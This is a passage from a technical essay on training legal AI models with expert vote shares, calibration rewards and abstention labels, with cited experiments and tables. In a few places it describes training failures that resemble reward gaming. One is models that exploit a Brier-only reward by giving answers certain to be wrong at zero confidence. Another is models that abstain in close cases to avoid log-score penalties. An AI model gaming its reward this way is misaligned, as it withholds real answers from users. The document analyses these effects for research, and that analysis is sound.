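A proper scoring rule also can't correct for scoring forecasts against the wrong votes. The Brier score is proper, but if the developer scores every forecast against the majority's answer, a forecast of 1.0 gets no penalty and a forecast of 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.09. The model then learns to predict the hard label.

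### A reward model that predicts the vote share

In the earlier chat experiments, training Bradley–Terry reward models on every annotator's choice didn't help them identify disputed pairs. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, more directly trained language models to compare two answers and write down the probability that a random rater would prefer the second.

One study compared two ways of using 50,000 votes. One model was trained on 5,000 pairs of answers with ten votes each, with the vote share as the target. The other was trained by reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one vote each. Its reward, 1 minus the Brier penalty, is highest on average when the model states the vote share.

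When the researchers simply asked Gemma-2-9B for a probability, the average squared gap between its answer and the vote share was 0.126. The gap fell to 0.097 after training on vote shares and 0.076 after training on single votes. Accuracy, measured by agreement with the majority, rose from 78% to 83% with vote shares and 87% with single votes. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of single votes to the larger number of different pairs, but the two models also used different training methods, so the advantage could come from either difference or both.

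The votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas. The team also tested its models on 1,000 items rated by three people each, but measured only how often the models matched the majority. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to state the vote share among another model's personas, but not how well it would do with lawyers' votes.

Even a perfect reward model of this kind doesn't make the policy model express doubt. As in the earlier 60–40 case, the policy model gets the most reward by always giving the majority's answer, and mentioning the 30% of lawyers who disagree doesn't increase it. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) similarly predicts that a model trained with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise will be overconfident, because such rewards encourage accuracy but aren't a proper scoring rule.

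Some training methods are designed to preserve variety instead of maximising reward. *FlowRL* (2025), for example, trains a model to match a distribution of rewards, so that it keeps several ways of solving a problem in mathematics or code. But a model can give varied answers without expressing doubt in any of them. If seven in ten lawyers thought a statute applied, a legal model that gave each conclusion in proportion to its votes would tell seven users in ten that the statute applies and the other three that it doesn't, without telling any of them that lawyers disagree.

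### A policy model that states a probability

To train a policy model to express doubt, the developer has to reward the probability it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give both an answer and its confidence *q*, and used the reward

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They prove that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right, with its true probability.

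Suppose 70% of experts say the statute covers a case and 30% say it doesn't, and a randomly chosen expert decides whether each answer is right. "Covered" with 70% confidence earns an average reward of 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49. "Covered" with 100% confidence earns 0.40, and "not covered" with 30% confidence earns 0.09. The model therefore does best by giving the majority's answer, with confidence equal to the share of experts who agree with it.

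The reward for being right is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, where a small model trained only on the Brier or log score ended up with almost no correct answers.

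Adding a reward for correct answers doesn't always solve the problem. If the developer combines it with the log score, the model scores higher by giving up whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. In a 60–40 case, answering "covered" with 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while answering "Unknown" with confidence near zero scores about 0. The model would therefore give up in the closest cases, where a stated probability is most useful. In one test, this combination reduced accuracy from 63% to 20% on easy questions and from 21% to 2% on hard ones. The reward from Damani and colleagues had almost no effect on accuracy in the same test.

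In their own experiments, Damani and colleagues report that the new reward greatly improved calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its share of correct answers. On the training task, which required combining several documents, the average gap between the two was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward. On six other datasets, it was 0.46 and 0.21. Accuracy was 63.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 62.1% with the new reward on the training task, and 53.9% and 56.2% on the other datasets. All these questions had reference answers, so the model learned to estimate its chance of being right. To teach it to estimate a vote share, the developer would have to grade its answers with the votes of individual experts.

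A model can also list several answers with a probability for each. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give three medical diagnoses at once. Its first diagnosis was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give one diagnosis and a confidence score, though the two diagnoses were about equally well calibrated. A question about coverage has only two answers, so "covered, 70%" already implies a 30% probability of "not covered". A list would be more useful when a provision has three or more competing readings.

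### Whose votes count?

A vote share depends on who votes. When aid workers left water containers in the desert, 65% of the public in Kahan's experiment found a violation, while most lawyers and judges did not. A developer could therefore label the same case 0.65 or something closer to 0.3. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats the vote share as the chance that a random annotator says yes, and explicitly assumes that the annotators represent the wider population. Lawyers who accept annotation work may not represent the profession.

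Hard labels have the same problem, since a different group of experts can have a different majority. The best remedy for both kinds of label is to define the group before collecting answers and keep its description with the label.

Small panels also give imprecise shares. If 70% of lawyers would say "covered", the share in a random panel of ten will usually be between 50% and 90%. Unlike the bias in majority labels, these errors tend to cancel out over many similar cases, because the average panel share equals the true share.

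### Ten unsure lawyers or two confident camps

A vote share also doesn't distinguish personal uncertainty from disagreement. Ten undecided lawyers who have to answer yes or no can produce the same 0.5 label as two equal camps that are each certain. The difference matters to a client because more research might persuade the undecided lawyers, but when confident camps disagree, the outcome may depend on which judge hears the case.

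*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that a developer can build soft labels by counting votes or by asking annotators for probabilities. Asking for probabilities helps only if the developer keeps the individual answers, because the average is 0.5 both when every lawyer is undecided and when confident lawyers are evenly split. Individual answers let the developer separate personal uncertainty from disagreement, as the *DELTA* formula does. If the developer has only yes-or-no votes, asking the same lawyers about some cases again can help, since undecided lawyers are more likely to change their answers.

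The design of the reward model matters too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a model on soft labels to predict the average and spread of a bell curve of scores. A bell curve has one peak, so it can't represent two camps with nobody in between. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows several peaks and found them more often for chat answers that human raters disagreed about more. To use such a model in law, a developer would need graded answers, because yes-or-no votes don't show how confident the experts are.

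### An average that is nobody's view

Averages can also hide differences in method. Suppose 60% of a group are textualists, who put a statute's words first, and 40% are purposivists, who put its purpose first. The textualists are 95% sure that the ban covers an ambulance entering the park to collect an injured visitor, and the purposivists are only 5% sure. The group's average is 0.59, although nobody in it thinks the question is close. *PEBS* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary reward models, where pooling everyone's preferences produces an average rater who matches no actual person.

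One reply is that a vote share doesn't have to match any expert's reading, just as an election poll can report 59% support even though no voter casts 59% of a vote. The objection that nobody holds the average view is stronger against a policy model that turns the average into a legal argument, for instance by telling the user that the text slightly favours the ban, which neither camp believes.

A second reply is to model the camps separately. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a set of reward functions, each with a consistent viewpoint, so that the share of functions that score one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer it. The developer doesn't need to know which camp each annotator belongs to. In the ambulance case, the method might give 60% of the weight to an answer based on the statute's text and 40% to one based on its purpose.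 But lawyers may not divide so neatly, since the same person may rely on text in one area of law and purpose in another.

### Court rulings and correct readings

A vote share of 0.7 can understate a court's chance of ruling that the statute applies, because deciding by majority makes the more popular answer more likely to win. The European Court of Human Rights sits in benches of three, seven or 17 judges (Xu, T.Y.S.S et al., 2024, *Through the Lens of Split Vote*). If each judge independently had a 70% chance of favouring one side, that side would have a 78% chance of winning before three judges, 87% before seven and 96% before 17. Real judges influence one another and follow precedent, as lower courts had to after *Smith*, so the actual chance could be quite different.

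The chance that the majority's reading is correct depends on how reliable the lawyers are, so 0.7 does not measure it. The same is true of the 6–3 vote in *Smith*. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) compares soft labels made from vote counts with labels from the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates how reliable each annotator is and then calculates the probability of each possible true answer. The model assumes that a correct answer exists, but Hart and Dworkin disagreed about whether a contested case has one.

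A probability label can be useful if the developer and the user know which of three things it measures. If randomly chosen experts grade the answers, the calibration reward trains the model to give the share of experts who agree. If a named court's later rulings are used as the grades, the model learns to give the chance of winning in that court. If the grades record the correct reading of the statute, it learns to give the chance of being right. A legal model trained on expert grades should therefore say "about 70% of the lawyers surveyed thought the statute applied", because a user could easily take "70% likely to apply" as a forecast of the ruling.

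### Experiments outside law

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Peterson and colleagues collected labels from about 51 people for each image. Training image classifiers on soft labels, which record the share of people who chose each label, made them better calibrated and more robust. But the paper criticises this line of research for not comparing soft labels with label smoothing, a simple technique that moves a fixed amount of probability away from every recorded answer. The benefit might therefore come from making the model less confident about every image, including those people agreed on.

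*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compares hard and soft labels on 9,553 bullying comments. Five people had rated the severity of each comment, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of them. The table compares the two kinds of label in this study and in three datasets from Singh and colleagues. F1 is an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

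| Task | Distance from the annotators' votes, hard → soft | Accuracy, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues: ambiguous images | KL 0.596 → 0.406 | 78.5% → 78.1% |
| Singh and colleagues: whether one sentence follows from another | KL 0.367 → 0.319 | 51.8% → 55.3% |
| Singh and colleagues: politeness | KL 0.430 → 0.361 | 52.0% → 52.0% |
| Bisharat and colleagues: severity of bullying | Brier 0.294 → 0.155 | F1 0.685 → 0.696 |

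Soft labels brought predictions closer to people's votes on all four tasks. Across Singh and colleagues' three datasets, KL divergence fell by about 20% on average. The 32% they report as the average is the figure for images alone. The gains in accuracy were much smaller. Accuracy rose clearly on one of the three datasets, and F1 rose by about one point on the bullying comments. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), vote shares also improved the fit to annotators' answers but reduced F1.

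Label smoothing lowered the Brier score on the bullying comments only to 0.271, so training on the annotators' votes did more than make the model less confident overall. But most of the improvement didn't require retraining. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number to make it less confident, reduced the Brier score from 0.294 to 0.182. A slightly more complex adjustment, fitted to the vote shares, reduced it to 0.144. Training on the vote shares and then applying the same adjustment gave 0.137. A developer with an existing model should therefore try the adjustment before retraining.

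The soft-label models did worst on comments that all five people had given the same rating, because the models rarely made predictions close to certainty. This could be a serious problem in law, where most questions may be settled.

### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Xu and colleagues ran the closest legal experiment, adding judges' votes to about 11,000 human-rights cases. A model called LegalBERT predicted whether the court had found a violation of each article an applicant relied on. The team trained it on the court's decisions and then on the judges' vote shares, and also tried temperature scaling. The gaps in the table are average distances from the judges' vote share, in percentage points.

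| Training | Gap, unanimous votes | Gap, split votes | F1, unanimous votes | F1, split votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 25.1 | 41.0 | 69.3 | 53.7 |
| Soft labels | 24.7 | 40.7 | 67.3 | 46.2 |
| Hard labels with temperature scaling | 37.2 | 28.3 | 69.3 | 53.7 |

Soft labels barely improved the fit to the judges' votes and reduced F1, especially on split votes. The test set had only 112 split votes, so the size of that drop is uncertain. Even with soft labels, the model's predictions were about 41 points from the judges' votes in those cases. For a bench of seven, always predicting 0.5 would have been closer, since the most lopsided split, 6–1, is 36 points from 0.5.

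Temperature scaling pushed nearly all predictions towards the middle, which is the only reason it seems to do better on split votes. On unanimous votes, this moved the model further from the judges. Over the whole test set, temperature scaling cut the usual calibration error, measured against the court's decisions, from 23.8 to 3.0, but the gap from the judges' votes grew from 26.2 to 36.6. A model's confidence can therefore become a much better estimate of its chance of being right while becoming a worse estimate of how the judges divided.

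This is weak evidence against soft labels from independent lawyers. About 93% of the votes were unanimous, so their soft and hard labels were identical. Most splits in seven-judge benches had a single dissenter, which changes the label only from 1 to 0.86 or from 0 to 0.14. The judges had also deliberated together, and some may have kept their disagreement to themselves. LegalBERT is an old, small model, and a newer one might learn more from the same votes. The results do suggest that a developer can't expect much from replacing court decisions with court votes.

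### When a probability label is worth collecting

A probability label is worth collecting when the user wants to know how lawyers are split and the developer can get independent answers to one precise question. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that single votes on many different cases can be enough for training. Testing takes more votes per case, because one vote can't show whether a prediction of 0.7 was accurate for that case. If 50 lawyers answer each test case, the typical error in a 70–30 vote share is about 6 points. With ten lawyers, it is about 14 points.

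The test set should also include settled cases, because soft-label models did poorly on unanimous comments. If a model predicts that 20% of lawyers doubt whether the dealer who held a gun to a buyer's head "used" it, its estimates of disagreement are no longer informative.

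## How do the two kinds of label compare on the same cases?

Suppose a developer asks ten lawyers whether a provision covers each of four cases. In case A, all ten say yes. In case B, seven say yes and three say no. The lawyers split 5–5 on both C and D, but in C each lawyer is about 95% sure of their answer, while in D every lawyer thinks it is close to a coin toss. The developer can record the majority's answer, drop every case with less than 80% agreement, label those cases as abstentions, or store the vote share.

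| Case | Majority label | Drop below 80% | Abstain below 80% | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10–0 | Covered | Covered | Covered | 1.0 |
| B: 7–3 | Covered | None | Abstain | 0.7 |
| C: 5–5, all confident | Depends on a tie rule | None | Abstain | 0.5 |
| D: 5–5, all unsure | Depends on a tie rule | None | Abstain | 0.5 |

The next table shows which answers each scheme rewards. The soft-label entries apply to a model that outputs a probability and receives a calibration reward.

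| Scheme | Answer it rewards | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Covered" in A and B, and the tie rule's choice in C and D | The three dissenters in B, and the ties in C and D |
| Dropping | "Covered" in A, and nothing in the others | Everything about B, C and D |
| Abstention | "Covered" in A, and "lawyers disagree" in the others | Which side led in B, and by how much |
| Soft label | "Covered" at 100% in A and 70% in B, and either answer at 50% in C and D | The difference between C and D |

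All four also lose the lawyers' reasons.

Ties are a problem for the majority label. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), which uses recordings that several listeners had sorted by emotion, points out that a model can look wrong for choosing an answer that tied for the most votes. If the tie rule records "covered" in case C, a model that answers "not covered" gets no reward, although half the panel agrees with it. Hiring an odd number of lawyers only hides the problem because, as *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on learning from disagreement, notes, an odd panel can't record an even split. The closest nine lawyers could come on case C is 5–4, and one person's vote would then decide the label.

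### Turning votes into abstentions

Ten votes can give eleven counts, from 0 to 10. The 80% rule turns these into three labels: "covered" for 8 to 10, "not covered" for 0 to 2, and "abstain" for 3 to 7. A developer who has kept the counts can change the rule at any time. For example, lowering the threshold to 70% changes case B's label back to "covered". *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) similarly notes that, for pairs of chat answers, applying a threshold to a soft label easily recovers a binary preference.

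A developer who has kept only the label "abstain" can't recover the lawyers' vote count from it. The label could stand for any of five counts, including 3–7, where most of the lawyers think the provision doesn't apply. To find out which count it was, the developer would have to ask the lawyers again.

A vote share also leaves out how many lawyers voted, so 0.5 could mean one out of two or fifteen out of thirty. Keeping the individual votes preserves that number and may also help training. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, an experiment on images, a model that cycled through ten separate votes per image had a lower log loss (0.537) than one trained on the average of the votes (0.579), though this comes from only five training runs. With each image's full set of votes, drawing single votes and training on the shares gave almost the same result (0.505 and 0.510), and majority labels did much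 worse (0.728).

### How many lawyers does a vote share need?

An abstention label can take little work to produce. In 1992, one lawyer who knew that two circuits had ruled opposite ways on trading guns for drugs could have labelled the question in *Smith* as contested without polling anyone. A vote-share label always needs a panel, and a small panel gives a poor estimate of how experts are divided.

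Suppose 90% of lawyers think a provision covers a case. Three random lawyers will still split with probability 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 27%. If only 60% think so, the three will be unanimous with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28%. With three lawyers, the vote share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so thresholds of 70%, 80% and 95% all produce the same labels.

The table applies the 80% rule to larger panels. The last column is the standard error, or typical sampling error, of the vote share when lawyers are evenly divided. It equals 0.5 divided by the square root of the panel size.

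| Lawyers per case | A 90–10 case gets "abstain" | A 60–40 case gets a definite label | Standard error of an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 28% | 0.29 |
| 10 | 7% | 18% | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3% | 2% | 0.09 |

If each answer takes 15 minutes, 1,000 cases need 750 hours of lawyers' time with three lawyers per case, 2,500 with ten and 7,500 with thirty. An abstention label based on a vote needs the same panel as a soft label, so it saves money only if the developer trusts one lawyer to predict which cases other lawyers would dispute. Relying on one lawyer is risky because the students in Farnsworth's surveys were less likely to call a statute ambiguous when they cared about the result.

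A developer can save time by starting with three lawyers and adding seven only if they split. A 99–1 case then needs 3.2 lawyers on average, a 90–10 case 4.9 and a 60–40 case 8.0. But this procedure records 28% of the 60–40 cases as unanimous, and it raises their average recorded share from 0.60 to 0.63. The developer should therefore also send a random sample of the unanimous cases to the full panel, to estimate how much disagreement the first three lawyers missed.

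### One set of votes for three uses

A developer can use both abstentions and probabilities. Each lawyer records an answer, a confidence level and a short reason, and the developer keeps all three. The developer trains the model on the probabilities and then, without changing the labels, decides when the model should decline to answer, based on how much harm errors would do in each use.

Some legal projects already keep this kind of record. *Mining Legal Arguments*, for example, published every annotator's labels along with the final ones. Confidence levels would distinguish cases C and D, which have the same vote share. They can also make a small panel's answers more informative. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) builds soft labels from a few annotators' answers and their stated confidence. However, that method assumes each item has one true label, and the paper tested it on items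 on which annotators largely agreed, so its results are weak evidence about contested statutes.

The right response to case B depends on who is asking. The penalties in the table are invented. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and declining earns 0.

| Use | Penalties | When the model commits itself | Case B | Cases C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 1 for either mistake | Always, with the vote share | "About 70% of lawyers say covered" | An even split, with both readings |
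| Compliance advice | 9 for a wrong "not covered", 1 for a wrong "covered" | "Covered" above 50%, "not covered" below 10% | "Treat the statute as applying" | Refer to a lawyer |
| Agent about to delete records | 49 for a wrongful deletion | Deletes only if the chance that the statute doesn't apply is above 98% | Keep the records and ask | Keep the records and ask |

In legal research, the user is a lawyer who can check the answer, so there is little benefit in declining to give one. The stored reasons and confidence levels are useful here. In case C, the model should set out the two readings. In case D, it should also say that the lawyers were unsure and that further authority might change their minds.

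In compliance advice, the cautious answer to case B is clear even though the lawyers disagree, but a model trained on abstention labels would have referred that client to a lawyer. It may be worth paying for more experts where disagreement is greatest. In *AIReg-Bench*, experts' compliance ratings varied most on Article 10 (data) and Article 15 (accuracy and security) of the EU's AI Act.

The agent is the hardest case because a panel can't easily justify a threshold of 98%. Suppose a statute may require a company to keep certain customer records, and all ten lawyers on a panel say it doesn't. Even if 26% of the profession disagreed with them, a panel of ten would be unanimous about 5% of the time. Ruling out more than 2% dissent with the same confidence would take about 150 unanimous lawyers. For an irreversible action, the agent should therefore rely on binding authority or a person's approval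 rather than a predicted vote share.

A vote share also isn't a forecast of a court's ruling, so the developer would have to compare vote shares with later rulings before treating a 70% share as the compliance client's chance of losing.

### Comparisons outside law

The combined design works only if a model can predict which cases divide people. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on detecting sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models also predicted disagreement on more comments than actually divided the annotators, and they ranked comments by disagreement only slightly better than a simple word-frequency baseline. Singh and colleagues found a larger relative improvement on pairs of sentences with 100 votes each. Soft labels raised the correlation between the model's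 uncertainty and the annotators' from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still low.

Few studies directly compare soft labels with dropping disputed items. *Noise or additional information?* (Jamison and Gurevych, 2015) compares them on five language tasks. Its scores are correlations for political bias and sadness, and F1 for the rest.

| Task | Combined label | Low-agreement items dropped | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
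| Political bias in blog sentences | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.223 |
| Whether a program stemmed a word correctly | 0.797 | 0.796 | 0.766 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.513 | 0.543 | 0.499 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.789 |
| Sadness of headlines | 0.446 | 0.453 | 0.450 |

They report that dropping items helped significantly in four of the tasks, though for political bias it helped only on the hardest sentences, where the correlation rose from 0.144 to 0.210. A stricter cut-off reduced the overall score for political bias to 0.140 and the score for sadness to 0.326, because it left too little training data.

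These results favour dropping contested cases if the goal is to predict a single accepted answer. They don't show that dropping them is better for a model that should report disagreement, because the test mostly compared predictions with one combined label and didn't score how well they matched the spread of votes. The models are also more than a decade old.

In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained hate-speech classifiers on majority labels, on soft labels, or only on posts whose annotators all agreed. Each classifier declined to classify a post when its confidence was low. While keeping 95% accuracy, the majority-label model could classify 48% of posts, the unanimous-only model 44% and the soft-label model 32%. At 85% accuracy, the three models could classify almost the same share.

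The soft labels were at a disadvantage because each post had only one to five votes. The team also turned the votes into probabilities with a softmax function. Applied to raw counts, that function gives 0.73 for both a 2–1 split and a single vote, so the probabilities don't separate disagreement from missing data. Accuracy again meant agreement with the majority, so the test doesn't measure how well each model predicts the split.

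The same paper has the best evidence for the combined design. Khurana and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the vote shares for sentence pairs that each had 100 votes. The main model, trained on majority labels, declined to answer when its probabilities were far from that estimate or too evenly spread. At 90% accuracy, it could answer 36% of the pairs, compared with 8% when it relied on its own confidence alone. The test had only 312 pairs, and a similar method gave no clear benefit on the original hate-speech test, where votes were scarce. Vote shares may therefore be most useful for deciding when to decline, if some cases have many votes.

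Evidence about reward models is thinner and mixed. In a simulation, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) replaced clear preferences with nearly even ones and found that the reward model made worse choices. The paper suggests that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. The experiment shows that clear pairs are more useful for training than ambiguous ones, but it doesn't test whether discarding ambiguous pairs helps. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) found that including some tied pairs improved training. *ResponseRank* (2025), which used annotators' agreement as soft labels, concluded that soft labels can be difficult to use effectively.

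Dropping cases is riskier when the disputed ones are mostly of one type. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) looks for arguments that leave a premise unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit arguments, which majority voting tended to record as absent. When trained on soft labels, the model found 71% of them instead of 61%, although the training objective changed too. Legal disputes might also cluster around one provision, and dropping those cases could remove most of what the model would learn about it.

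### The missing experiment on statutes

No published experiment appears to compare soft labels with abstention labels or dropped cases on whether a statute applies. The legal reward models from Franzone and colleagues learned to abstain only when evidence was missing. Xu and colleagues studied split votes at the European Court of Human Rights but didn't test abstention labels or dropped cases. They found that split-vote cases were harder than unanimous ones, as measured by how much the facts helped their model predict the outcome. Among the split-vote cases, though, that measure had almost no correlation with how divided the judges were (−0.07), so a threshold based on it would be poor at separating 6–1 votes from 4–3 votes.

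A direct test would need about 1,200 statutory cases, each with fixed facts, a date and one precise question. The cases should include both ordinary questions from users and points on which courts have disagreed. Ten lawyers would answer each of 1,000 training cases, and thirty different lawyers would answer each of 200 test cases. At 15 minutes an answer, the 16,000 answers would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

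The researchers could create all four sets of labels from the same votes and train the same model on each. They would need another set with cases dropped at random, to separate the effect of removing disputed cases from that of having less data. They should also repeat the comparison with equal hours of lawyers' time instead of equal numbers of cases, since 10,000 answers could cover 1,000 cases with ten lawyers each or about 3,300 with three.

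The 1,015 French passages from Floro and colleagues could make cases easier to find, but a new panel would have to decide whether each article covers the facts.

The test should measure how close each model comes to the thirty lawyers' vote share and how much harm its mistakes and refusals cause. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that measures of fit to people's votes assess calibration, not the quality of decisions. The researchers should report settled and contested cases separately and publish results for each case as well as a ranking of the schemes. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two groups of annotators disagreed substantially about individual items but still ranked six models identically.

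The most informative comparison would vary the penalty for a wrong answer. With no reward for declining, an 80% cut-off suits a penalty of 4, so a model trained on abstention labels with that cut-off might do best at that penalty. If the penalty fell to 1, the model would decline case B when it should answer, and the developer would have to retrain it. A model trained on vote shares would need only a new threshold. The experiment would show whether the vote-share model is less accurate than the abstention model at a penalty of 4.
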